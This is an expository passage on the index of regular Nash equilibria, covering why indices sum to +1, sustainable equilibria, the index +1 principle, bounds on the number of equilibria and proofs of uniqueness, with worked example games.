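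## The sign attached to each regular equilibrium

Which equilibria pair up depends on the path we follow. In the coordination example, the Lemke–Howson path pairs the mixed equilibrium with either of the pure ones, depending on which label we allow to be missing. But it never pairs the two pure equilibria with each other, because every regular equilibrium has a sign and these paths only join equilibria of opposite sign.

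### The index of a regular equilibrium

The index of a regular equilibrium $p^*$ is the sign of the determinant of *minus* the Jacobian:

$$\operatorname{ind}(p^*) = \operatorname{sign}\,\det(-J).$$

Each regular equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, which is the sign of the determinant of $-J$. In the coordination example, $-J$ has the same determinant as $J$ because there are two free probabilities. This determinant is 4 when both play A, 1 when both play B, and −4/9 at the mixed equilibrium, so the indices are +1, +1 and −1.

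In general, $\det(-J) = (-1)^m \det J$, where $m$ is the number of free probabilities, so the minus sign matters when $m$ is odd. At a strict equilibrium, the eigenvalues of $J$ are the payoff gaps, which are all negative. Those of $-J$ are all positive, so every strict equilibrium has index +1. Van Damme's survey omits the minus sign but still states that pure equilibria have index +1 and that the indices in a regular game add up to +1. Without the minus sign, both statements are false whenever $m$ is odd. An example is von Stengel's game with three rows and two columns, where $m$ is 3:

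| Equilibrium | $\det J$ | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | −3 | +1 |
| Top and middle rows mixed, both columns mixed | 4/9 | −1 |
| Middle and bottom rows mixed, both columns mixed | −4/5 | +1 |

The indices add up to +1, but the signs of $\det J$ add up to −1.

The factorisation of the determinant simplifies the index. In $\det(-J)$, each unused strategy contributes minus its payoff gap, which is positive at a regular equilibrium, and the probabilities of the used strategies are positive too. Therefore

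$$\operatorname{ind}(p^*) = \operatorname{sign}\,\det(-M),$$

where $M$ is the matrix of the indifference equations. The index depends only on the strategies in use, so it does not change if we add or delete strategies that are not best replies to the equilibrium. With two players whose supports both have size $s$, the index is $(-1)^{s-1}$ times the sign of the product of the two bordered determinants. Lloyd Shapley gave a formula of this kind for two-player games in 1974.

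### Why the indices add up to +1

In every regular game, the indices of the equilibria add up to +1. The proof uses the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which applies to a smooth field of arrows on a bounded region with a smooth boundary. Suppose the arrows point outward everywhere on the boundary, and the field's matrix of derivatives is non-singular wherever the arrow has length zero. Then the signs of the matrix's determinants at these points add up to the region's Euler characteristic, a whole number that depends only on the region's shape and is 1 for every convex region. On an interval, this means a function that is negative at the left end and positive at the right end crosses zero upwards one more time than it crosses downwards.

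Ritzberger applied this approach to games by reading the equilibrium equations as a field of arrows. We cannot use the theorem on these arrows directly, because on the boundary they point along it: a strategy with probability zero keeps probability zero. As in Harsanyi's proof, we therefore add a small logarithmic term to each payoff. The rate of change of $p_i(k)$ becomes

$$p_i(k)\,\big[U_i(k,p_{-i}) - U_i(p)\big] + \varepsilon\,\big[1 - K_i\,p_i(k)\big].$$

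When $p_i(k)$ is zero, this rate is $\varepsilon$, so the arrows now point inward. The space of profiles has corners, but we can cut them off by keeping only the profiles at which the product of all players' probabilities is at least some tiny number. This region is convex with a smooth boundary. The rate at which the logarithm of the product rises includes a term $\varepsilon/p_i(k)$ for every strategy. On the boundary, at least one probability is tiny, which makes its term very large, so the arrows point inward there too.

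If we reverse all the arrows, they point outward, and the theorem applies to the reversed field. The signs of the determinants of *minus* the original field's matrix of derivatives, taken at the zeros, therefore add up to +1. For small $\varepsilon$, there is exactly one zero near each equilibrium of the original game and none elsewhere, as we saw from the implicit function theorem. The determinant at each zero is close to that of $-J$ at the nearby equilibrium and has the same sign, so the indices add up to +1. Van Damme's sketch of this proof describes the arrows as pointing outward before the reversal, which would explain the missing minus sign.

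If $P$ equilibria have index +1 and $Q$ have index −1, then $P - Q = 1$, so the number of equilibria is $P + Q = 2Q + 1$, which is odd.

Harsanyi's paths lead to the same sum. Along a smooth path of solutions, the determinant of minus the matrix of derivatives changes sign exactly where $t$ switches between rising and falling. A path that leaves $t = 0$ and returns to it therefore joins an equilibrium with index +1 to one with index −1. The path from $t = 1$ starts with a positive determinant and, if it is smooth, also ends with one, so the distinguished equilibrium has index +1. The exception is the earlier game in which both players get 1 for any match. Its solution set crosses itself, and the path that continues straight through the crossing ends at the mixed equilibrium, which has index −1.

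### Pure equilibria require mixed ones

Suppose a regular game has $k \ge 1$ pure equilibria. Regular equilibria are quasi-strict, and a pure quasi-strict equilibrium is strict, so all $k$ have index +1. Since the indices of all equilibria sum to +1, at least $k - 1$ equilibria have index −1, and these must be mixed. Equivalently, as Gül, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993) state in *A Bound on the Proportion of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Generic Games*, if a generic game has $2\alpha + 1$ equilibria, at least $\alpha$ of them are mixed.

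The coordination example has two pure equilibria and one mixed one, which is the minimum. Van Damme's survey at one point gives the bound as at least $2k - 1$ mixed equilibria, which would require three here. But $2k - 1$ is a lower bound on the total number of equilibria, and the survey later gives the correct bound for mixed ones.

A game can have more mixed equilibria than the bound requires. Suppose two players each choose one of $n$ actions, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. This game has $2^n - 1$ equilibria, one for each non-empty set of actions, in which both players choose each action in the set with equal probability. Both players have the same payoff table, so the product of the bordered determinants is positive, and the index is $(-1)^{s-1}$ when the set has $s$ actions. With three actions, the three pure equilibria and the one that mixes over all three actions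 have index +1, and the three that mix over two actions have index −1. The game therefore has four mixed equilibria, although the bound requires only two.

### Irregular equilibria and connected sets

At an irregular equilibrium the determinant is zero and has no sign, but we can find an index by changing the payoffs slightly. Govindan and Wilson (2004) obtain the index of a connected set of equilibria by adding up the indices of the equilibria near it in a nearby generic game. The sum is the same for every regular game close enough to the original. Equilibria may appear or disappear near the set as the payoffs change, but only in groups whose indices add up to zero. An isolated equilibrium is a connected set with one point, so it has an index too. The indices of all the connected sets in a game still add up to +1.

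In the one-cell game, a small change in the payoffs either removes the equilibrium where both players choose B or splits it into a strict one with index +1 and a mixed one with index −1, so the indices sum to zero in both cases. The mixed equilibrium of the Solan game also has index zero, since small payoff changes either remove it or split it into two equilibria with opposite signs. We can check this without changing any payoffs, because the game's only other equilibrium is strict and so has index +1, and the indices of all the equilibria must sum to +1.

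This shortcut requires knowing all the other equilibria. Pahl gives a method that uses only the indifference equations at the equilibrium itself. In the Solan game, these equations reduce to a multiple of $z^2 = 0$. If we treat two expressions as equal whenever the equations make them so, every expression reduces to the form $a + bz$, and these expressions form a space of dimension 2. The method uses the largest subspace that contains every multiple of its elements and in which any two elements have product zero. Here, that subspace consists of the multiples of $z$ and has dimension 1. The absolute value of the index is the dimension of the whole space minus twice the dimension of the subspace, or $2 - 2 \times 1 = 0$. For a triple root, the expressions have the form $a + bz + cz^2$ and the subspace consists of the multiples of $z^2$, so the result is $3 - 2 \times 1 = 1$.

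### Which indices are possible

As we saw, every isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of a two-player game is regular, so its index is +1 or −1. Pahl proves that every integer is the index of some isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of a three-player game.

To get an equilibrium with index 5, for example, we combine two real unknowns $x$ and $y$ into the complex number $z = x + iy$. The function $z^5$ is zero only at $z = 0$. As $z$ circles zero once, $z^5$ circles it five times in the same direction, so the zero has index 5. Replacing $z$ with $x - iy$ reverses the direction and gives index −5. The real and imaginary parts of $z^5$ are polynomials in $x$ and $y$, and Datta's construction turns them into the indifference equations of a three-player game. Pahl shows that the index stays the same. Each regular equilibrium contributes at most 1 to the total index, so every regular game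 close enough to this one has at least five equilibria near the original equilibrium.

At the zero of $z^5$, all first derivatives are zero, so the rank of the Jacobian is two below full. Pahl shows that if the rank is only one below full, an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium must have index 0, +1 or −1. This result covers every isolated, completely mixed equilibrium in games with three players and two strategies each.

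### What index zero means

If an equilibrium or connected set of equilibria has non-zero index, every sufficiently small change in the payoffs leaves at least one equilibrium near it, because the indices of the nearby equilibria must still add up to the same non-zero number. When the rank falls short by one, as in the Solan game, Pahl proves the converse for isolated, completely mixed equilibria, that arbitrarily small payoff changes can remove an equilibrium with index zero.

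The converse is false in general. Hauk and Hurkens showed in 2002 that a connected set of equilibria can have index zero and still survive all small payoff changes. It is an open question whether an isolated, completely mixed equilibrium can do both. Pahl expects that one can. Datta's construction does not settle the question, because the game it produces has more payoffs to change than the original polynomials have coefficients.

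The equivalence holds again if we also allow duplicate strategies, which are new pure strategies with the same effect as an existing pure or mixed strategy. *O'Neill's Theorem for Games* (Govindan, Laraki and Pahl, 2023) recounts Govindan and Wilson's result that a connected set has index zero exactly when, after adding suitable duplicates, an arbitrarily small payoff change leaves no equilibrium near it.

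Their own theorem applies to connected sets of equilibria of any index. Barrett O'Neill had proved in 1953 that near a connected set of fixed points of a continuous map, a small change to the map can produce any finite list of fixed points with any integer indices that add up to the index of the set. In the version for games, we choose finitely many profiles near the connected set and give each an index of +1 or −1, again adding up to the index of the set. After we add suitable duplicate strategies, some arbitrarily small payoff change makes exactly these profiles the equilibria near the set, with the chosen indices.

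The paper illustrates this with a game by Kohlberg and Mertens:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

This game has six pure equilibria, joined in a closed loop by segments of mixed equilibria. It has no other equilibria, so the loop has index +1. On one segment, player 2 plays left and player 1 mixes between top and bottom. To keep only the midpoint of this segment, we duplicate the left column and add tiny bonuses that make player 1 want to match top with the first copy and bottom with the second, while player 2 wants the opposite. A few more tiny bonuses make the other row and columns strictly worse, which leaves a game of matching pennies with tiny stakes. Its only equilibrium corresponds to the midpoint and has index +1. If the bonuses instead make both players want to match,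 the result is a coordination game with three equilibria. The two ends of the segment have index +1, and the midpoint has index −1. We can therefore infer little from the index of a connected set about which of its points will survive a particular change.

Pahl's theorem suggests that a stronger version might allow other integers besides +1 and −1, as O'Neill's original theorem does.

### Should we expect only equilibria with index +1?

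Like all regular equilibria, those with index −1 pass all the robustness tests described earlier. In *The Index +1 Principle*, McLennan (2016) nevertheless argues that we should not expect to observe them repeatedly. The argument assumes that an isolated equilibrium will keep recurring only if it is stable under some natural process of adjustment. An equilibrium is stable if players who start near it stay near it and eventually return to it. A process is natural if players change their strategies only in directions that do not lower their own expected payoffs, given what the others currently do, and if it stops only at Nash equilibria. The argument also relies on a theorem that Demichelis and Ritzberger proved in 2003, which states that any isolated equilibrium that is stable under a natural process has index +1.

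To see why, take the left-hand sides of the equilibrium equations as the rates of change. If a regular equilibrium is stable, no eigenvalue of $J$ has a positive real part. The real eigenvalues of $-J$ are then positive, and the others come in conjugate pairs with positive products. The determinant of $-J$ is therefore positive, so the index is +1. At the mixed equilibrium of the coordination example, the eigenvalues of $J$ are 2/3 and −2/3, and the positive one makes a small deviation shared by both players grow.

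The conclusion holds for any natural process. We can gradually blend any such process into one in which some player's payoff strictly rises whenever the profile is not an equilibrium. Every blend also moves away from each non-equilibrium profile, so no new resting points appear and the index cannot change. Demichelis and Germano also show that equilibria have the same indices under essentially all dynamics. We can therefore reject an equilibrium with index −1 without knowing exactly how players adjust.

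McLennan found no experiment designed to test the principle, but several involve games with multiple equilibria. Cooper and colleagues gave each of seven groups of eleven people a different coordination game. Play converged to a pure equilibrium in every group, though sometimes to one that was worse for both players than another. Cox and Walker studied a market with two firms and three equilibria. One firm supplies the whole market in the two equilibria with index +1, and both firms produce in the one with index −1. Over 30 rounds, play generally converged to an equilibrium, but never to the one with index −1.

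These results fit the principle, but many experiments are short. In one study of the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, randomly rematched players did not settle on a pure equilibrium within 15 rounds. They may just have needed more time. Signalling games, in which an informed player sends a message and the other player reacts, are harder to reconcile with the principle. Brandts and Holt induced subjects to play an equilibrium with index zero. Anderson and Camerer extended the game to 30 rounds, and subjects sent the message that this equilibrium excludes about as often in the later rounds as in rounds 9 to 12. McLennan suggests that play might eventually move away from the equilibrium, but that it could also persist if only confused players send the unusual message, because the other player then has no reason to react to it differently.

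The assumption about stability is also open to question. McLennan acknowledges that players who understood a gradual adjustment process would exploit it instead of following it. Players who fully understood the situation would go straight to an equilibrium, and we could not use stability to predict which one. McLennan therefore presents the index +1 principle as a guide with possible exceptions, "not a law of economics".

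### Sustainable equilibria

Another argument for index +1, which does not involve adjustment, starts from Roger Myerson's suggestion to view an equilibrium as a social norm that develops when members of a society play a game many times. In the battle of the sexes, he considered the two pure equilibria sustainable as norms, but not the mixed one. Josef Hofbauer then defined an equilibrium as sustainable if we can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding or deleting strategies that are not best replies to it. Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020), in *On Sustainable Equilibria*, prove that a regular equilibrium is sustainable exactly when its index is +1. Von Schemde and von Stengel had already proved this for two players.

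In the coordination example, we can make both playing B the only equilibrium by giving each player a third option, X. The table shows a player's own payoff, which is the same for both players.

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

X is always better than A, so neither player chooses A. With A ruled out, B is always better than X, so both play B. Adding X is allowed because X is not a best reply to B. No such addition can make the mixed equilibrium the only one, because its index would remain −1 and the only equilibrium of a game must have index +1.

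The other direction of the proof is harder. If an equilibrium has index +1, the indices of the others sum to zero. A theorem by Heinz Hopf then lets us alter the map from Nash's existence proof away from this equilibrium so that it has no other fixed points. Govindan and colleagues add strategies to the game that reproduce the effect of the altered map.

### Where index +1 and stability differ

An equilibrium can have index +1 without being stable. In the matching game with three actions, the equilibrium where both players mix equally over all three has index +1 and is sustainable. At this equilibrium, $J$ has the eigenvalues 1/3, 1/3, −1/3 and −1/3. The two positive eigenvalues give two directions that lead away from the equilibrium, but the determinant of $-J$ is positive because two of the eigenvalues of $-J$ are negative. The equilibrium is unstable under every natural process. If both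 players shift slightly towards the same action, their common payoff rises above 1/3. A natural process never lowers this payoff, so play cannot return to the equilibrium, where the payoff is 1/3. Hofbauer conjectured that every regular game has at least one equilibrium with index +1 that is stable under some natural process. According to Govindan and colleagues, the conjecture is still open.

For a connected set of equilibria, McLennan replaces +1 with the set's Euler characteristic, which is 1 for a point and 0 for a closed loop. If a natural process makes the whole set stable, the set's index must equal its Euler characteristic. The loop of equilibria in the Kohlberg–Mertens game has index +1, so no natural process makes the whole loop stable.

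In other games, the stable set has index zero. Suppose three players each choose A or B, and all get 0 if they make the same choice and 1 otherwise. This is the smallest three-player case of a family of games studied by Balkenborg and Vermeulen. All three players mixing equally is a regular equilibrium with index +1, but it is unstable. In all the other equilibria, one player chooses A, another chooses B, and the third plays any strategy. These equilibria form a closed loop with six corners, whose index equals its Euler characteristic, 0. Near the loop, players who adjust towards better replies raise the common payoff to its maximum of 1, so the loop is stable.

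Yet an arbitrarily small payoff change can remove the loop. One such change gives player 1 a tiny bonus for making the same choice as player 2, player 2 a bonus for matching player 3, and player 3 a bonus for matching player 1. At each corner of the loop, some player now gains by moving to the next corner, and no equilibrium remains near the loop. The unstable mixed equilibrium is regular, so it survives every small payoff change.

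## What regularity says about uniqueness

The theorems so far don't settle whether a regular game has a single equilibrium, since an odd number can be 1 or 75. They do rule out even numbers, so if we have found an even number of equilibria in a regular game, there must be at least one more. Regularity and the index together also give two ways to prove that a game has only one equilibrium.

### Two regular equilibria imply a third

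A regular game never has exactly two equilibria, and we can use this to show that a third equilibrium exists without knowing in advance that the game is regular. Suppose we have found two equilibria of a game, and the Jacobian has a non-zero determinant at both. If there were no others, every equilibrium would be regular, so the game would be regular and could not have exactly two. There must therefore be a third. The argument does not apply to the one-cell game, where both players get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, because one of its two equilibria is irregular.

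In a regular game, the indices of the equilibria add up to +1, so if we have found $a$ equilibria with index +1 and $b$ with index −1, there are at least $|a - b - 1|$ more. In von Stengel's game with three rows and two columns, we might find only the pure equilibrium and the one that mixes the lower two rows. Both have index +1, so there must be another equilibrium with index −1, and it must be mixed.

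An odd number of equilibria does not prove that a game is regular. Yannick Viossat gives an example in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* Two players each choose between two risky options and a safe one. The safe option always pays 0. A risky option pays 0 if the other player chooses the same one and −1 otherwise. The game has three equilibria, in each of which both players choose the same option. Changing both players' payoffs from 0 to $\varepsilon$ when they both choose the second risky option changes the number of equilibria. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, that equilibrium disappears and two remain. If it is positive, there are four, because the players can also mix between the second risky option and the safe one. All these games are irregular, since the safe option is an unused best reply when both players choose the first risky option. Viossat notes that, similarly, for every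 $k \ge 2$ some game with exactly $k$ equilibria has games arbitrarily close to it with a different number.

Sufficiently small changes to the payoffs of a regular game don't change its number of equilibria. Apart from a closed set of measure zero, the space of games of a given size therefore consists of open regions, and all games in the same region have the same odd number of equilibria. When both players have at least two strategies, games in some regions have one equilibrium and games in others have several. If we draw the payoffs from a distribution whose density is positive everywhere, each region has positive probability, so neither uniqueness nor multiplicity is exceptional.

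### How often a 2×2 game has one equilibrium

Suppose we draw the eight payoffs of a 2×2 game independently from the same continuous distribution. Each player has a best reply to A and one to B. Each of these four replies is equally likely to be A or B, and they are independent because each depends on a separate pair of payoffs. The 16 possible patterns are therefore equally likely, and the earlier count of 2×2 equilibria gives the number of equilibria for each.

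| Pattern of best replies | Patterns out of 16 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| At least one player has the same best reply to A and B | 12 | One pure |
| One player wants to match, the other to mismatch | 2 | One mixed |
| Both want to match, or both want to mismatch | 2 | Two pure, one mixed |

The game has one equilibrium with probability 7/8 and three with probability 1/8. The mean number of equilibria is $7/8 + 3/8 = 1.25$. These values do not depend on the distribution, because only the order of the payoffs matters.

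The mean number of equilibria does depend on whether the players' payoffs are independent. If both players always receive the same payoff, the game has three equilibria exactly when the two highest of the four payoffs are in diagonally opposite cells. Wherever the highest payoff is, the second highest is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells, so the probability of three equilibria is 1/3 and the mean number is 5/3. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the two players can't both want to match or both want to mismatch, so there is always exactly one equilibrium.

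### How many equilibria a game can have

The matching game with $n$ actions, in which both players get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, has $2^n - 1$ equilibria. Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in *A theorem on the number of Nash equilibria in a bimatrix game* (1997) that no nondegenerate $n \times n$ game has more. They also proved that for every odd number from 1 to $2^n - 1$, some $n \times n$ game has exactly that many equilibria.

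The labels in the Lemke–Howson proof give an upper bound on the number of equilibria. The nodes in that proof are the corners of a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. In a nondegenerate game, each corner belongs to at most one equilibrium, because the other player's strategy must have exactly the labels that the corner lacks. The artificial node 0 takes up one corner, so the number of equilibria is at most the number of corners minus one. Geometers know the largest possible number of corners for a given dimension and number of faces.

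| $n$ | Bound from corners | $2^n - 1$ | Largest number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 19 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 41 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 111 | 63 | at least 75 |

The bound proves the conjecture for $n$ up to 3. Hans Keiding proved it for $n = 4$ in the late 1990s, as did Andrew McLennan and In-Uck Park. In 1999, von Stengel disproved it for $n = 6$ with a 6×6 game that has 75 equilibria, and his construction gives counterexamples for every larger $n$. The case $n = 5$ stayed open until 2024, when Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel proved it in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*.

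The proof uses the index. Suppose an edge of the polytope joins two corners that both belong to equilibria. These corners share all but one of their labels. The other player's strategies in these equilibria have the complementary labels, so they also share all but one, and an edge joins them too. A two-step Lemke–Howson path therefore connects the two equilibria, so their indices are opposite. The three corners of a triangular face therefore cannot all belong to equilibria, because two of them would have the same index.

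More generally, if we count the artificial equilibrium and give it index −1, half of the equilibria have index +1 and half have index −1. The corners that belong to equilibria therefore form two sets of equal size, and no edge joins two corners in the same set. Ickstadt and colleagues used a computer to find the largest such sets in the 159,375 types of five-dimensional polytope with ten facets in which every two facets meet. The two sets never contain more than 32 corners in total, so there are at most 31 equilibria besides the artificial one. Polytopes with two facets that don't meet required a separate argument.

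In a paper of November 2026, Ickstadt and colleagues extend the method to games in which the players have different numbers of strategies. Counting corners gives a bound of $2n + 1$ equilibria for a nondegenerate $3 \times n$ game, and some game reaches this bound for $n = 3$ and every $n \ge 5$. Reaching it requires a polytope whose faces all have an even number of sides, because the indices must alternate around each face. For $n = 4$ the maximum is 7 instead of 9. A $4 \times 5$ game has at most 17 equilibria, although counting corners would allow 26.

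For large $n$, von Stengel's construction gives $n \times n$ games with roughly $2.41^n$ equilibria, while the number of corners grows roughly like $2.6^n$. The payoffs in these games must be chosen very precisely. Regular games with this many equilibria form open regions, but those can be tiny.

### Games with more than two players

In a nondegenerate two-player game, each pair of supports has at most one equilibrium, because the indifference equations are linear. With more players, one combination of supports can have several equilibria. McKelvey and McLennan determined the largest possible number of regular, totally mixed equilibria for any given number of players and strategies in *The Maximal Number of Regular Totally Mixed Nash Equilibria* (1997).

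*Counting derangements and Nash equilibria* (Vidunas, 2014) describes this number with a card game. Each player starts with one card fewer than they have pure strategies. We shuffle all the cards and deal them again, giving each player as many as before. The maximum is the number of ways to deal the cards so that nobody receives a card they started with.

Player $i$ has one indifference equation for each pure strategy except the reference strategy. Each equation is linear in each other player's probabilities separately and does not contain player $i$'s own. For polynomial equations of this kind, Bézout's theorem bounds the number of isolated solutions by the number of ways to assign the equations to players so that each equation goes to a player whose probabilities it contains and each player receives as many equations as they have free probabilities. McKelvey and McLennan showed that some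 games reach this bound.

With two players and equal numbers of strategies, the players must swap all their cards, so the maximum is 1. Three players with two strategies each have one card each and can pass the cards clockwise or anticlockwise, so the maximum is 2. With two strategies each, the maximum is 9 for four players and 44 for five. For three players, it is 10 with three strategies each and 56 with four. If one player has more cards than all the others together, no valid deal exists, which agrees with the earlier inequality on who can mix in a regular equilibrium.

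Vidunas notes that games with three players and two strategies each can have nine equilibria in total. In one such game, each player chooses A or B. B always gives a payoff of 1/4. A gives 1 if the other two players make the same choice and −1 if they differ.

- There are four pure equilibria. Either all three players choose A, or exactly one does.
- In three more equilibria, one player chooses B and each of the others chooses A with probability 3/8. For a player who mixes, the other two match with probability 5/8, so A pays $5/8 - 3/8 = 1/4$, the same as B. For the player who chooses B, A would pay only 1/16.
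- In the last two, every player chooses A with the same probability, either 1/4 or 3/4. The other two then match with probability 10/16, so A pays $10/16 - 6/16 = 1/4$.

All nine equilibria are regular. The four pure equilibria have index +1, and the three with one pure player have index −1. The completely mixed equilibrium with probability 1/4 has index +1 and the one with probability 3/4 has index −1, so the indices sum to $4 - 3 + 1 - 1 = 1$.

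### Equilibria of large random games

The extreme games are rare, so they reveal little about a typical large game. If we draw all payoffs of an $m \times n$ game independently from one continuous distribution, the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1, however large the game. A cell is an equilibrium if player 1's payoff is the highest of the $m$ in its column and player 2's is the highest of the $n$ in its row. This has probability $1/(mn)$, and there are $mn$ cells.

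Mixed equilibria account for the rest. For an $n \times n$ game, the indifference equations for full supports give each player $n$ numbers that add to 1, and these numbers describe an equilibrium only if they are all positive for both players. With normally distributed payoffs, each player's numbers are all positive with probability $1/2^{n-1}$, so the game has a completely mixed equilibrium with probability $1/4^{n-1}$. For $n = 2$ this is 1/4, and adding the one expected pure equilibrium gives the mean of 1.25 again.

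An equilibrium with full supports becomes very unlikely as $n$ grows, but the number of smaller supports grows faster. McLennan and Berg (2005), in *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*, derived a formula for the average number of equilibria. A 3×3 game has on average 1 pure equilibrium, 9/16 equilibria in which both players mix two strategies, and 1/16 completely mixed equilibria, for a total of 1.625. In large square games, the average grows by a factor of about 1.33 each time both players gain a strategy. Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, calculates from the formula that a 100×100 game has about $3 \times 10^{11}$ equilibria on average. In most of them, each player uses about 32 of the 100 strategies.

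Roberts also derives exact formulas for the mean number of equilibria when the players' interests coincide or conflict completely. The payoffs come from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values more often than the normal distribution. If both players get the same payoff, a 100×100 game has on average about $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ equilibria, of which about 50 are pure. If one player's gain is the other's loss, it has exactly one. The order is the same in 2×2 games, where the mean is 5/3 for identical payoffs, 1.25 for independent payoffs and 1 for opposed payoffs.

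Adding players raises the average number of equilibria further. Herings and Peeters (2001), in *A differentiable homotopy to compute Nash equilibria of n-person games*, quote McLennan's estimate that games with four players and six strategies each have about 2,037 equilibria on average. A minority of games with very many equilibria can raise these averages. In the 2×2 case, the mean is 1.25, but seven games in eight have only one equilibrium.

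Counting the equilibria of a particular game can be hard. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* translates a logical formula into a symmetric two-player game with one more equilibrium than the formula has satisfying assignments. Counting equilibria is therefore at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The game has a unique equilibrium exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so it is also hard to decide whether a known equilibrium is the only one.

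### Must a unique equilibrium be regular?

If a two-player game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is regular. By Nash's theorem, every nearby game has at least one equilibrium. As the payoffs approach those of the original game, these equilibria must converge to its only equilibrium, since the limit of equilibria is an equilibrium. Every small payoff change therefore leaves an equilibrium close to the original one. Jansen's *Regularity and Stability of Equilibrium Points of Bimatrix Games* proves that, in a two-player game, an isolated equilibrium with this property is regular. It follows that all nearby games also have exactly one equilibrium.

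A bimatrix game, even one with several equilibria, is regular exactly when all its equilibria are quasi-strict, so we can check regularity without computing determinants. As we saw, an irregular but quasi-strict equilibrium lies on a line of equilibria. If we follow the line far enough, either the probability of a used strategy falls to zero or an unused strategy becomes a best reply, and in both cases we reach an equilibrium that is not quasi-strict.

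With three players, a unique equilibrium can be irregular. In the earlier game where player 1 stays out of a game of matching pennies between the other two, joining is an unused best reply in the only equilibrium. That game still has a unique equilibrium after small payoff changes. *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* contains a game, which Viossat received from Eilon Solan, where arbitrarily small payoff changes can produce more than one equilibrium.

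Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses A or B. A player gets 1 for choosing differently from the player just before them and 0 for choosing the same. The only exception is that all three get 1 if they all choose A. Let $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ be the probabilities with which the players choose B. The player before player 1 is player 3, so player 1 expects $b_3 + (1-b_2)(1-b_3)$ from A and $1 - b_3$ from B. The advantage of A is

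$$b_3 - b_2(1 - b_3),$$

and the other players' advantages follow by moving around the circle.

If all three players choose A, this advantage is zero for each of them. The profile is an equilibrium, but B is an unused best reply for everyone, so the equilibrium is irregular. To show that there is no other equilibrium, we consider three cases.

- If all three players mix, player 1's indifference requires $b_3 = b_2(1-b_3)$, so $b_3 < b_2$. In the same way, player 2's indifference requires $b_1 < b_3$ and player 3's requires $b_2 < b_1$. These inequalities contradict each other.
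- If some player chooses B for certain, the next player must choose A, and the one after that must choose B. The player we began with would then rather choose A, which is a contradiction.
- If player 1 chooses A for certain and nobody chooses B for certain, player 2's advantage of A is $-b_3$. Player 2 would choose B for certain if $b_3$ were positive, so $b_3 = 0$. Player 1's advantage of A is then $-b_2$, and player 1 chooses A, so $b_2 = 0$ as well. The same argument applies to the other players.

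Now lower player 3's payoff from choosing B when the other two choose A, from 1 to $1 - \varepsilon$. When everyone chooses A, player 3 strictly prefers A, but player 1 is still indifferent. Suppose player 1 chooses B with a small probability $b_1$ while the others choose A. Player 2 then strictly prefers A. Player 3's advantage of A is $\varepsilon(1 - b_1) - b_1$, which is not negative as long as

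$$b_1 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

Every such profile is an equilibrium. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, player 1 can choose B with any probability up to about 0.0099. An arbitrarily small change in one payoff thus turns a unique equilibrium into infinitely many. The original game had only one because player 3 would switch to B for any positive $b_1$.

Viossat left open whether a game whose unique equilibrium is quasi-strict still has a unique equilibrium after any sufficiently small change in payoffs. A game whose only equilibrium is a triple root like Pahl's would be a counterexample, because a small payoff change can split such a root into three equilibria.

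Having only one correlated equilibrium is a stronger condition than having only one Nash equilibrium, and it survives small payoff changes for any number of players. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pure profile from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and no player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. Viossat proves that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is a quasi-strict Nash equilibrium, and every nearby game also has only one correlated equilibrium. Every nearby game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium.

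The game with three players in a circle must then have a second correlated equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, the mediator chooses with equal probability among the six profiles in which the players don't all make the same choice. A player told to choose A gets 1 with probability 2/3 by obeying and 1/3 by switching. A player told to choose B gets 1 with probability 2/3 either way, because switching sometimes leads to the profile where everyone chooses A. No player gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

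### Two ways to prove uniqueness

The indices of a regular game's equilibria add up to +1, so if every equilibrium has index +1, there is exactly one. Showing this doesn't require finding any equilibrium, but the argument must cover all the equilibria the game could have. For example, strict equilibria always have index +1, so a game whose equilibria are all strict has only one.

We can also apply this test to two-player zero-sum games, in which player 2's payoff is always minus player 1's. Consider a regular equilibrium in which both players mix, and let $B$ be player 1's block of the matrix $M$ of the indifference equations. Player 2's payoffs have the opposite sign, and the players' roles are reversed, so player 2's block is $-B^{\top}$. Therefore

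$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & B \\ -B^{\top} & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det(-M) = (\det B)^2 > 0.$$

Every such equilibrium has index +1, as does every strict one, so a regular zero-sum game has exactly one equilibrium.

If the set of equilibria is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, then an isolated equilibrium must be the only one. If there were a second, every point between the two would also be an equilibrium, so neither would be isolated. Since regular equilibria are isolated, finding one equilibrium with a non-zero determinant is enough to prove uniqueness.

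The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form a convex set. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a number $v$ such that player 1 has a strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of at least $v$, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most $v$. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when both players use such strategies. Player 1's strategy guarantees $v$ exactly when its expected payoff against each column is at least $v$. These conditions are linear inequalities, so if two strategies satisfy them, any weighted average of the two does too. The same argument applies to player 2.

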